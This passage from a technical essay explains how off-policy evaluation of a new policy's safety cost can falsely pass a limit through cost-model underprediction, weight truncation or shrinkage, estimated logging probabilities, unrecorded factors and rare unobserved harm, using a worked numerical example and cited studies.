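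Overestimating cost can be useful in a safety check. Suppose the log contains one instance of the risky action, and it was harmless. A model with a separate term for that action would put its cost at essentially zero, while Firth's penalty gives 0.5/2 = 0.25, close to the true 0.20. The penalty would also give 0.25 for a perfectly safe action after one harmless trial, so it would block some policies that meet the constraint. The protection is also short-lived, because after six harmless instances the prediction falls to 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071, below the 0.082 at which the direct estimate crosses the limit. An action with a true cost of 0.20 causes no harm in six trials about a quarter of the time.

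### A good average fit can hide a large local error

Analysts usually judge a cost model by its average loss on held-out logged decisions. An error on an action that the logging policy rarely takes barely changes that loss or the average prediction.

In the running example, a model with the true costs has an average squared loss of about 0.00215, because even perfect probabilities can't predict individual outcomes. Underpredicting the risky action by 0.19 adds

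0.001 × 0.19² ≈ 0.000036

or 1.7 percent. Yet the same error lowers the policy's estimated cost by 0.019, almost twice the limit. Logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, doesn't help much, since it rises by only about 2.9 percent. If the analyst could average the squared loss over the new policy's decisions instead, it would rise by about a fifth.

The wrong model may even score better on a small test set. When an instance of the risky action turns out harmless, a prediction of 0.01 has a squared loss of 0.0001, while the correct prediction of 0.20 has a loss of 0.04. The correct model scores better only when harm occurs, which happens in one instance out of five. The expected gap in loss between the two models reaches twice its standard error only when the test set has about 75 instances of the risky action, or roughly 75,000 decisions.

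Suppose instead that a model has no input that distinguishes the risky action from the others. Its best prediction is 0.0022 for every action, which equals the log's event rate and adds only 1.8 percent to the loss. Its direct estimate for the new policy is also 0.0022, a tenth of the true cost. More records would not change this estimate, because the model is misspecified.

In weather forecasting, average scores can hide local errors. Tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5 percent of grid points in global climate simulations. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 178 cyclones. The global scores of two models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, were within about 1 percent of each other. In the regions around cyclones, GenCast scored 3 to 5 percent better for most of the forecast period. Yet in roughly the first six days, it underestimated peak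 winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did, so even a score restricted to the right region did not reveal the error in peak wind, the most dangerous quantity.

Another model, FGN, predicted storm positions more accurately than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues could score in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. Wind forecasts and learned cost models differ, but both come from fitting an average dominated by ordinary cases.

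### Shrinking rare actions toward common ones

When an action has only a few records, the average of its recorded costs is very noisy. Analysts reduce the noise with regularisation, which penalises large differences between groups, or pooling, which uses data from similar groups. Both move the prediction for a rarely seen action toward the predictions for common ones.

A simple version of pooling treats the action as if the log held m extra records of it at the common cost:

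pooled prediction = (total recorded cost of the action + m × common cost) / (number of instances + m)

The table uses m = 200 and a common cost of 0.002, and assumes that harm occurs exactly as often as expected.

| Logged decisions | Instances of the risky action | Harmful instances | Pooled prediction | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.0029 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.068 | 0.0086 |
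| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.167 | 0.0185 |

With 10,000 decisions, pooling alone reproduces the error in the running example, even though the log contains two harmful events in ten instances. The policy still passes with 100,000 decisions. Less pooling would also produce the error, since with ten instances an m of 15 brings the prediction below 0.082.

Analysts accept this error because shrinkage usually improves accuracy. In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, had the smallest typical error in predicted probabilities in all but one scenario. It also kept the average prediction equal to the observed event rate. But in the scenario they examined by level of risk, it strongly overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. An analyst who chose a cost model by its overall accuracy would therefore tend to choose one that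 underpredicts the cost of the most dangerous actions.

They found a similar contrast in the records of 440 heart surgery patients, 16 of whom had complications at the site where surgeons accessed a blood vessel. The complication rate was 8.9 percent with conventional access and 2.3 percent with a closure device. After adjusting for other differences between patients, ordinary logistic regression estimated that the odds of a complication were 5.66 times as high with conventional access, while ridge regression estimated 3.1 times. The true ratio is unknown, but ordinary regression tends to exaggerate effects in small samples, so the lower estimate may be more accurate.

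Shrinkage underpredicts a rare action's risk only when that action is more dangerous than the common ones. If the action is unusually safe, shrinkage overpredicts its risk. Underprediction is likely to be more common in a safety log, because a careful logging policy avoids some actions for being dangerous. If the policy avoids an action for another reason, such as its price, there is no particular reason to expect underprediction.

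### Extrapolating from safe cases

When the log has no comparable records, the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared neural networks' predictions on familiar inputs with their predictions on altered or unfamiliar images and text, using eight datasets. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the predictions usually came to a constant, roughly the one the network would have predicted if it had to ignore its input. Under squared loss, that constant is the average training label.

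They trace this to the weaker signals that unfamiliar inputs produce in the network's later layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. In trained networks, these terms combine to give close to the best constant prediction.

For a cost model, the average label is the logging policy's average cost. A network that reverted completely to this average on the risky action would predict a cost of 0.0022 for it, and the direct estimate would be about 0.0020. If the log recorded no harm, the average would be zero. A safer logging policy lowers this default prediction, which makes the new policy's unfamiliar actions look safer even though the log contains no evidence about them.

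This tendency has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that it failed for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. They studied only inputs with many dimensions, and their experiments changed the whole input. A new policy may take an unfamiliar action in a familiar situation, and it is less clear that the network would then revert fully to the constant. Other networks continue the last trend in their training data, so their predictions can become very high or very low. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats both behaviours as failures to learn the underlying rule, and argues that the constant is in some respects more dangerous because a plausible value attracts less suspicion.

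A designer can exploit a network's tendency to revert to average predictions so that its default is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same answer earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, which is worse than the 0 for declining, so a network that reverts to the averages will decline. Most of an ordinary cost model's training labels are zero, so it defaults to predicting low cost, which is the opposite of cautious.

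*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a weather study that gives more direct evidence about the effect of missing extremes. Researchers trained an AI model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it could not forecast Category 5 storms. They concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker events to stronger ones.

### Missing and incomplete labels

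So far we have assumed that the recorded costs are accurate. If the log omits some of the harm, the model learns costs that are too low, and the doubly robust correction cannot fix this because it relies on the same records. If the log in the running example missed 55 percent of harmful events at random, then even with perfect weights the estimate would average 0.45 × 0.0218 = 0.0098, just under the limit.

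A log may contain no harm because someone always intervened in time. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state has a cost of zero, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision if the operators had not intervened. A cost model trained on these records predicts that heading toward an obstacle is safe.

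PROCO, a method from Xue and colleagues, starts from a written description of what counts as unsafe. A language model, instructed to err on the side of caution, turns the description into a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. PROCO also learns from the log how the robot moves, simulates what would happen next, and adds the unsafe outcomes to the training data. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check the program, so the method still used some recorded harm.

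PROCO was tested on 17 simulated robot tasks, in combination with three existing methods for learning safe policies from logs. All the unsafe data was removed from the training logs first. Costs are scaled so that 1 or less counts as safe. Each table cell gives the result without PROCO, then with it.

| Existing method | Average cost | Safe tasks out of 17 | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
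| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The policies became much safer but lost between half and nearly three quarters of their reward. Costs also rose on a task with a walking robot, where CAPS and LSPC had already been safe. With PROCO, the average cost of CAPS rose from 0.39 to 2.83 and that of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08. Xue and colleagues prove that their method won't make safety worse by underestimating danger, but the proof concerns the estimated values of logged states, so it doesn't rule out such increases. Because the policies were trained against a cost estimate, their costs also reflect how training tends to favour actions whose costs are underestimated.

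PROCO is designed to overpredict cost. Xue and colleagues required the program to label between 10 and 30 percent of the safe records as unsafe. In one task, the written rule defined the danger zone as anything within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program flagged 2 percent of safe records, a second with a 0.6-metre zone flagged 40 percent, and the third used 0.45 metres. Such a cost function may be good for training a cautious policy, but it is useless for checking whether a policy's cost is below a small limit. If it gave a cost of 1 to a tenth of harmless decisions, almost any policy's estimated cost would be around 0.1 or higher, and even the logging policy would fail a limit of 0.01.

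In other logs, a safety monitor stops each episode at the first violation, so the log marks the moment of failure but none of the decisions that led to it. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, trained a driving policy on such labels. The learned estimate of future cost was close to zero almost everywhere except at the violation itself, even when the car was already dangerously near other vehicles. (How errors pass between time steps is a matter for a later section.)

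One remedy spreads the cost of a violation over the earlier decisions. A sequence model predicts, after each step, whether the episode will end in a violation, and each step receives the change in that prediction as its cost. If the predictions run 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 before a violation, the steps receive 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The method then adds the missing 0.1 to the last step so that the total equals the recorded cost of 1.

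Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a hazard, with 5,000 logged episodes for each. They report that violation rates fell roughly fivefold. The method was also more robust than competing methods to moving the stop labels by up to 15 steps or reversing the labels of a fifth of the episodes. They trained policies with several cost budgets and reported the one with the fewest violations. If they counted those violations in the simulator, an operator with only a log could not choose a policy the same way.

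Redistributing the cost leaves the total unchanged, so it cannot restore harm that the log never recorded. If an episode would have had three violations without the monitor but the log records only one, the redistributed costs still add up to one. This matters if the new policy will run without the monitor. Gelo and colleagues also caution that their method finds steps that tend to precede violations, not necessarily the steps that cause them.

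When the log has no cost labels, a cost model can learn from examples of behaviour that people judged undesirable. *OSIL* (2026) estimates how likely a behaviour is to be undesirable and uses that probability as its cost. The learned cost matched the true cost function in most test environments, and the method tolerated some mislabelled examples. Before comparing such a score with a limit, an operator would need to know how much actual harm each value represents.

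### When cost models overpredict

A cost model can also overpredict because of how the analyst selected its training data. Harmless records are plentiful and add little information, so King and Zeng recommend keeping all the events and only a sample of the rest. Where half of the selected records are events, the fitted log-odds are too high by

ln[(1 − τ)/τ]

where τ is the event rate in the full data. For the logging policy's rate of 0.0022 this is 6.1, which makes the odds about 450 times too high. King and Zeng give a simple correction, which is to subtract this amount from the constant. An analyst who forgot to do so would reject nearly every policy. Gelo and colleagues warn of a milder form of the problem, in which logs with too many unsafe episodes lead to overly cautious policies.

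Weather researchers disagree about how widespread underprediction is. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that three AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much. The errors were larger for records broken by wider margins.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern, because looking only at extreme outcomes selects the cases that exceeded expectations. They tested four newer AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and scored them on all occasions, including those when no record was broken. These systems beat the leading physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records at almost every lead time. For heat, their advantage grew as the records became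 more extreme, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) likewise found that AI ensembles missed fewer heat records entirely.

Even a perfect cost model can seem to predict too little if it is tested only on harmful events. In the running example, a perfect model predicts a cost of 0.20 for the risky action, but every harmful event has a cost of 1, so its prediction would look too low in every case reviewed. To learn whether a model's predictions are too low, an analyst has to choose test cases by situation and action, without regard to outcome.

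## How truncated or misestimated weights leave the error in place

Correct weights would let the doubly robust estimate correct for a cost model that underpredicts, but in practice the weights are often wrong. Some analysts truncate large weights to keep the estimate stable. Others have to estimate the logging probabilities, sometimes from a log that lacks the information needed to estimate them accurately.

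### Why analysts cap large weights

A single record with a large weight can outweigh the rest of the log. In the running example, a log of 1,000 decisions contains about one instance of the risky action. If that instance is harmful, its residual is 0.99 and it adds 100 × 0.99 / 1,000 = 0.099 to the estimate, almost ten times the limit. If it is harmless, it subtracts 0.001. The estimate is right on average over many such logs, but it can be far off for the single log the operator has.

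Weights can be much larger when an episode contains many decisions, because the weights from each step are multiplied together. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated 100,000 episodes of a standard test problem in which a car has to climb a hill. They scaled the reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, and the weighted rewards averaged 0.191. The largest weighted reward they observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a common confidence bound that depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on a quantity that cannot be negative. When they reduced every weighted reward above a threshold to that threshold, the lower bound was 0.154. A threshold of about 100 worked best.

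Truncating the weights at a threshold τ replaces w with the smaller of w and τ. The general error formula then becomes

average error = −E_μ[(w − τ)₊ (c − ĉ)]

where (w − τ)₊ is the amount by which the weight exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not.

The table shows the effect on the doubly robust estimate in the running example. Scatter is the standard deviation of the estimate across logs of 10,000 decisions each.

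| Threshold τ | Error left in place | Average estimate | Scatter | Result on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0171 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 | False pass |
| 38 | 0.0118 | 0.0100 | 0.0053 | At the limit |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0218 | 0.0140 | Violation detected |

The average estimate exceeds the limit only when the threshold is above about 38. With a threshold of 10, the estimate is almost always below the limit, and it varies so little from log to log that an analyst could easily think it is accurate.

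Analysts usually judge an estimator by its mean squared error, which is the square of its average error plus its variance. Truncation can be the right choice by that standard and still cause a false pass. In the example, the threshold with the smallest mean squared error is about 65 for a log of 10,000 decisions. For a log of 1,000 decisions it is about 16, and the estimate averages 0.0058. For any log shorter than about 3,300 decisions, the threshold with the smallest mean squared error puts the average estimate below the limit.

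Truncation doesn't always improve accuracy, either. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes it as practitioners' standard response to unstable weights, and reports tests on datasets where the true answer was known and no weight exceeded 50. The median change in error was zero with thresholds of 5, 10 and 50, and a threshold of 10 helped in at most a quarter of the settings. The paper recommends truncating only where the weights have no such ceiling. An analyst whose weights are already bounded may therefore lose much of the correction for little gain in accuracy.

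### Cautious for reward, unsafe for cost

Thomas and colleagues wanted a lower bound on reward. Reducing the largest values of a non-negative quantity can only lower its mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. The worst outcome is a bound so low that the operator rejects a good policy.

An upper bound doesn't have this protection. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, point out that an upper bound on the truncated mean may not be an upper bound on the true mean. They were estimating how much a policy's rewards vary, which requires both upper and lower bounds, but the same reasoning applies to cost.

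In the running example, the weighted estimate with a threshold of 10 averages 0.0038. A common 95 percent upper bound, the estimate plus 1.64 standard errors, averages about 0.0062 with 10,000 decisions and 0.0046 with 100,000. More data moves the bound further from the true cost of 0.0218, because the 95 percent confidence applies only to the truncated mean.

Thomas and colleagues' method for choosing the threshold also fails when adapted to cost. They set aside a twentieth of the data and use it to find the threshold that should give the highest lower bound on reward. Lowering the threshold raises this bound by reducing the noise but lowers it by reducing the mean, so the best threshold balances the two effects. For cost, an analyst would look for the lowest upper bound instead. Reducing the noise and reducing the mean both lower that bound, so the analyst would always choose the lowest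 threshold available.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, deal with this problem in a test for policies trained in simulation. The test uses logs from a safe policy that is already running, and approves the new policy if an upper bound on its cost is below the limit. They cap the weights, and their guarantee assumes that no weight ever reaches the cap. If some do, the bound is too low, which they call "the only anticonservative direction". They also prove a limit on the size of this error. For a single decision with a maximum cost of 1, it reduces to

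missing cost ≤ 1 − E_μ[w̄]

Correct weights average 1, so the amount by which the average capped weight falls below 1 is the share of the new policy's behaviour that the estimate leaves out. In the example, a threshold of 10 gives an average weight of 0.91, so the estimate could be missing a cost of up to 0.09, nine times the limit. The actual missing cost is 0.018. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of 0.0038 doesn't justify approving the policy. An operator who knows both policies' probabilities can calculate the average weight without any cost data.

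The share of logged decisions with weights above the threshold is a less useful warning. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) gives an error bound whose truncation term grows with this share. In the example, only 0.1 percent of logged decisions have weights above 10, but they represent a tenth of the new policy's decisions.

This asymmetry concerns weighted costs, which are never negative. In a doubly robust estimate, the direction depends on the sign of the residuals. With the earlier pessimistic model, which predicts a cost of 0.40 for the risky action, a threshold of 10 gives an average estimate of 0.0398 instead of the correct 0.0218. Truncation is cautious in this case because it preserves most of an overestimate. What matters is the model's error on the actions with large weights, so a model that overpredicts only on common actions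 gives no protection. (A later section describes a repair for upper bounds that starts from a deliberate overestimate.)

### Shrinking and switching

Truncation is one of several ways to reduce large weights. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive two of them by minimising upper bounds on the mean squared error. The first bound assumes nothing about the quality of the reward model, except that its predictions are within the possible range. It leads to ordinary truncation, which they call pessimistic shrinkage. The second bound takes account of the model's average loss on logged data, and leads to what they call optimistic shrinkage:

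w̄ = λw / (w² + λ)

The analyst chooses λ. When λ is zero the result is the direct estimate, and as λ grows the weights approach their true values.

"Pessimistic" here refers to the assumed quality of the model, not to caution about safety. Pessimistic shrinkage with a threshold of 10 produces the false pass in the first row of the table above.

Optimistic shrinkage can be worse, because the reduced weight rises until the true weight reaches the square root of λ, then falls. With λ = 100, a true weight of 10 becomes 5, but a true weight of 100 becomes 0.99. The risky action then has almost the same weight as the other actions, which get 0.89. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.0030, hardly more than the direct estimate of 0.0028. It would reveal the violation on average only if λ were above about 6,100.

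Optimistic shrinkage is based on the idea that large weights mostly add noise if the model is good. But the model's average loss on logged data barely reflects a severe error on the risky action, as the previous section showed.

Su and colleagues compared the two methods in 108 settings based on nine classification datasets, using the best possible value of λ each time. With trained reward models, truncation was significantly better in 49 to 58 settings and optimistic shrinkage in 28 to 30, depending on how they trained the model. With a model that predicted zero for everything, optimistic shrinkage was better in 51 settings and truncation in 21. They scored both methods by mean squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so these results don't show which method is safer for costs.

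*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2017) goes further than truncation with a switch estimator, which uses the model alone where the weight is above a threshold and the weighted or doubly robust formula elsewhere. Tsiatis and Davidian suggested a similar hybrid in 2007. In the running example, truncating at 99 gives an average estimate of 0.0216, while switching at 99 gives 0.0028, the same as the direct estimate.

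In their tests on ten datasets, the switch estimator did better than the standard methods. But they also prove that when situations are varied and the reward model could be badly wrong, no method can improve on the weighted or doubly robust estimate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Any larger gain from switching therefore depends on the reward model being better than the worst case.

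### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how wrong the model is, which the analyst doesn't know. Most methods estimate the variance from the log, add an estimate of the squared bias, and choose the threshold with the smallest total.

Wang and colleagues cautiously assume that the model could be wrong by the maximum amount on every action above the threshold. In the running example, the new policy takes the risky action in a tenth of its decisions and the maximum cost is 1, so the assumed average error from switching is 0.1. With 10,000 decisions and correct weights, the scatter is only about 0.014. The method therefore keeps the weights, and the estimate is right on average.

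When the log is short, the same method can discard the only evidence that an action is dangerous. Suppose a log of 500 decisions contains one harmful instance of the risky action. That record makes the estimated standard error of the weighted estimate about 100/500 = 0.2, twice the assumed error from switching, so the method switches to the model.

Other methods estimate the average error from the log. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduced MAGIC, which blends a model's estimate with a weighted one. It measures the model's error as the distance from the model's estimate to a confidence interval around the weighted estimate. If the interval includes the model's estimate, the measured error is zero. Thomas and Brunskill deliberately let this measure start too low, because noise is usually the bigger problem in a small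 log. Wang and colleagues found that MAGIC tended to rely on the model because it underestimated the model's error.

The method that Su and colleagues recommend calculates three estimates of the average error and uses the smallest. One of them averages (w̄ − w) times the residual over the log, so it depends heavily on how many harmful events the log contains. Suppose a log of 10,000 decisions has ten instances of the risky action and only one is harmful, which happens about 27 percent of the time when there are ten. With full weights, the doubly robust estimate is 0.0118, just above the limit. Minimising the estimated error gives a threshold of about 45 and lowers the estimate to 0.0069, so the choice of threshold alone turns a detected violation into a false pass. With two harmful instances, the expected number, the threshold is about 65 and the estimate is 0.0151, still above the limit.

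SLOPE, a method from *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020), chooses a setting without estimating the average error. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) explains that the analyst orders the settings from noisiest to least noisy and computes a confidence interval for each. The analyst then goes down the list until an interval fails to overlap with at least one earlier interval, and picks the setting just before it. For truncation, the list runs from the highest threshold to the lowest.

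If the log contains no harmful instance of the risky action, SLOPE tends to select the heaviest truncation. With ten harmless instances in 10,000 decisions, and the expected amount of harm from the other actions, every threshold gives an estimate between 0.0018 and 0.0028. All the intervals overlap, so SLOPE selects the last threshold on the list. Every threshold gives a false pass on that log, so the choice doesn't change the result there. It matters if the analyst applies the same threshold to later logs, or chooses it on a small part of the data, as Thomas and colleagues did. A twentieth of 10,000 decisions is 500, and a sample of that size has about a nine in ten chance of including no harmful instance of the risky action.

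SLOPE can make the same choice even when the log contains the expected two harmful instances. These are the approximate 95 percent intervals:

| Threshold | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0218 | −0.006 to 0.049 |
| 38 | 0.0100 | −0.0004 to 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0018 to 0.0076 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0022 to 0.0038 |

Because the first interval is so wide, every interval overlaps with all the earlier ones. SLOPE therefore picks a threshold of 1, and the estimate is 0.0030. Overlap is a reasonable basis for choosing an estimator with low overall error, and in reinforcement learning tests SLOPE was consistently competitive with the alternatives or better. But for a safety check, an interval that extends to almost five times the limit is a reason to withhold approval.

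### Estimated logging policies

So far the analyst has known the true weights and chosen to reduce them, but often they are unknown. Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, give the example of decisions made by people, who don't record the probability of each choice. Their method first fits a model of the logging policy, then fits the reward model to minimise the variance of the final estimate. The estimate is still doubly robust.

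Lee and Paik add that a correct reward model is hard to get in many problems, so in practice the result depends on a correct model of the logging policy. Chandak and colleagues warn that their estimates may be biased if the logging probabilities are themselves estimated, and they advise against using their method in that case if an application needs firm guarantees.

Rare actions have the least reliable estimated probabilities and the largest weights. A log of 1,000 decisions has about a 37 percent chance of containing no instance of the risky action. To avoid probabilities of zero, analysts often smooth the counts, for example by adding one imaginary instance of each possible action. If there are ten possible actions and the log contains one real instance of the risky one, its estimated probability becomes 2/1,010, or about 0.002, and its weight falls from 100 to about 50.

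Some analysts instead set a minimum probability. A minimum of 0.01 has the same effect on the risky action as truncating its weight at 10, though analysts may not think of it as truncation.

Regularisation can lower a cost model's prediction for a rare, dangerous action. In a model of the logging policy, it tends to pull the action's estimated probability up toward that of common actions, which makes the weight too small. An analyst who regularises both models can end up with a cost prediction that is too low and a weight too small to correct it, which is the combination most likely to cause a false pass.

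### Factors missing from the log

The error formula assumes that the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and its cost. This assumption is often doubtful when people made the decisions, because they may have acted on things they saw but did not record.

Suppose the logged decisions in the running example come from a clinic, and the risky action is a treatment that harms every frail patient and nobody else. A fifth of patients are frail, so the treatment's average cost is 0.20, as before. The doctors usually notice when a patient is frail and avoid the treatment, but the log doesn't include frailty. The new policy has no data on frailty either, and it gives the treatment to a tenth of all patients.

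| | Frail patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Cost of the treatment | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the logged treatments | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| True weight | 2,000 | about 81 |
| Weight that the analyst uses | 100 | 100 |

Only one in a hundred of the logged treatments went to a frail patient, so the treatment's average cost in the log is 0.01, and a cost model trained on this log predicts the same value. The analyst sees that the doctors used the treatment in one decision out of a thousand and gives it a weight of 100. The model's residuals average zero, so the doubly robust correction adds nothing. The direct, weighted and doubly robust estimates are all 0.0028, while the true cost is still 0.0218.

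One missing input has made both the cost model and the weights wrong. The cost model averages over a group with far too few frail patients, and the weight for frail patients is twenty times too small. The usual checks don't reveal this. The model's predictions match the costs in new data from the clinic, the weights average 1, and the three estimates agree exactly, but all three lack the same information, so their agreement isn't reassuring. A longer log from the same doctors would give the same answer and make it look more precise.

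Recorded probabilities would solve the problem if they reflected what the doctors saw. The weight for frail patients would then be 2,000, and the doubly robust estimate would be right on average even though the cost model still couldn't identify frail patients. But the estimate would be extremely noisy, because a log of 100,000 decisions contains only about one treated frail patient.

Thomas and Brunskill simulated a case where a model could never match the truth but the logging probabilities were known. As the data grew, the model's error levelled off, while the error of their weighted doubly robust estimate kept shrinking. A software system can record its probabilities when it makes each decision, so hidden factors are mainly a problem for logs of human decisions and for systems that didn't record their probabilities.

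Hidden factors can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is. If doctors reserved a drastic treatment for the sickest patients, it would look more dangerous in the log than it would be for an average patient. Danger is more likely to be underestimated when the people making the decisions were trying to avoid harm and were good at it. The log alone is usually not enough to tell which error occurred.

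### Actions with no logged data

If the logging policy never took an action, no choice of weights can correct the model's error on that action. In *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, London and Joachims study policies that can recommend items created after the log was collected, such as new songs or advertisements. They prove that with exact logging probabilities, the average error of the doubly robust estimate equals the model's average error on the new actions multiplied by how often the new policy takes them.

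One proposal is to train the model with more weight on logged decisions that resemble the ones the new policy will make. This may improve the predictions, but the method's guarantee includes a term for how well the best available model can fit both the old and the new decisions. The term is zero if the model has the right form. Otherwise the analyst can't measure it, because the log has no outcomes for the new actions. The guarantee therefore can't rule out the kind of misspecification that causes false passes.

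Estimating the logging policy can hide the problem. Smoothing gives a small positive probability to an action that the logging policy could never take, so the action passes a check for zero probabilities. Its weight is then finite, but the log has no records of the action to weight. The average weight is a better check. The new policy takes the risky action in a tenth of its decisions, so if that action never appears in the log, the weights average about 0.9 instead of 1.

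An operator who doesn't want to rely on the cost model for untried actions can assume that each has the maximum cost. If the maximum is 1 and all other decisions have an expected cost of 0.002, the new policy could take untried actions in at most 0.8 percent of its decisions and still meet the limit of 0.01. The policy in the example takes the risky action in 10 percent of its decisions.

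## Why correct weights often fail to reveal a rare cost

Suppose the logging system recorded exact probabilities, the log includes everything that influenced the costs, and the analyst did not truncate any weights. The doubly robust estimate is then right on average, even if the cost model underpredicts. But when harm is rare and its weight is large, most logs can give an estimate far below the true cost.

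### Right on average, too low in most logs

In the running example, a logged decision is a harmful instance of the risky action with probability 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002. The chance that a log of 2,000 decisions contains no such instance is

(1 − 0.0002)^2000 ≈ 0.67

Suppose the log has two instances of the risky action, both harmless, and the other actions cause as much harm as expected. Each of the two has a residual of −0.01 and a weight of 100, so together they add 2 × 100 × (−0.01) / 2,000 = −0.0010 to the estimate. The doubly robust estimate is 0.0018, even lower than the direct estimate of 0.0028. If one of the two had caused harm, the estimate would have been about 0.052.

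| Harmful instances of the risky action | Share of logs | Average estimate | Result against the limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.0020 | False pass |
| 1 | 27% | 0.0515 | Violation detected |
| 2 | 5% | 0.1010 | Violation detected |
| 3 or more | 1% | Above 0.15 | Violation detected |

These estimates average 0.0218, the true cost, but hardly any log gives an estimate near that value. The estimate is about a tenth of the true cost in two thirds of the logs and more than twice the true cost in the rest.

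The average weight revealed truncation and missing actions, but it does not reveal a rare cost. When the log has two risky actions in 2,000 decisions, the average is almost exactly 1, because the risky action appears in the right proportion and only the harm is missing.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes the same failure in computer simulations of rare events. The paper shows that importance sampling, the general technique behind the weighted estimate, in effect estimates the probability of a narrower event than the intended one when the sample is too small and the sampling distribution is a poor match. In the example, 0.0018 is likewise an accurate estimate of something narrower, the harm from all the other actions. A researcher running a simulation can choose a better sampling distribution, but an operator can't change the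 policy that produced an existing log.

Logs are more likely to lack a harmful instance when the weight is large. If the logging policy had taken the risky action in 1 percent of its decisions, the weight would be 10 and only 2 percent of logs would lack a harmful instance. If it had taken the action once in 10,000 decisions, the weight would be 1,000 and 96 percent of logs would lack one. In that second case, a single harmful instance would push the estimate to about 0.5.

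### When the more harmful policy looks safer

The same problem can reverse a comparison between two policies, as Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) show in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*. In their example, the new policy always takes an action with a reward of 1. The logging policy takes that action with probability p and otherwise takes one with a smaller reward, so the new policy is better. But if the better action never appears in the log, the new policy's weighted estimate is zero and an analyst would prefer the logging policy. With n records, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at least one half when p is below about 0.69/n.

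A smaller p makes the old policy worse but also makes the analyst more likely to prefer it. In the simplest case, from a shorter version of the paper, Doroudi and colleagues set p to 0.1 and use a single record, so the analyst picks the worse policy 90 percent of the time. If the analyst instead ran each policy once, the worse one would never rank first.

For costs, the reversal makes the more harmful policy look safer. In the running example, the new policy is ten times as harmful as the logging policy, but the weighted estimate makes it look safer in about two thirds of logs with 2,000 decisions. When a log contains no harmful instance of the risky action, all the recorded harm comes from the other actions, which the new policy takes slightly less often.

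Doroudi and colleagues attribute the reversals to skew. A few very high estimates balance many low ones, so the typical estimate is below the average. The skew grows as the new policy moves further from the logging policy. In one simulation, a policy with a true value of about 39.5 had a median weighted estimate of 0.010, while a much worse policy, with a true value of about 1.4, had a median of 0.98.

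Dividing by the sum of the weights can make the reversals more frequent. In another simulation, Doroudi and colleagues compared a short-sighted policy with a better one whose reward comes later. Both policies had the same distribution of weights. With 1,000 logged episodes, the ordinary weighted estimate was higher for the short-sighted policy about 60 percent of the time, and the normalised estimate was higher for it about 95 percent of the time.

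One of their remedies is to compare two policies only if the log is large enough for the largest possible weights. They acknowledge that this rule is too conservative to be very practical. In the running example, the weighted estimate ranks the two policies correctly more than half the time once the log has about 3,500 decisions, but the rule would require over nine million.

### An error bar that shrinks when the estimate is too low

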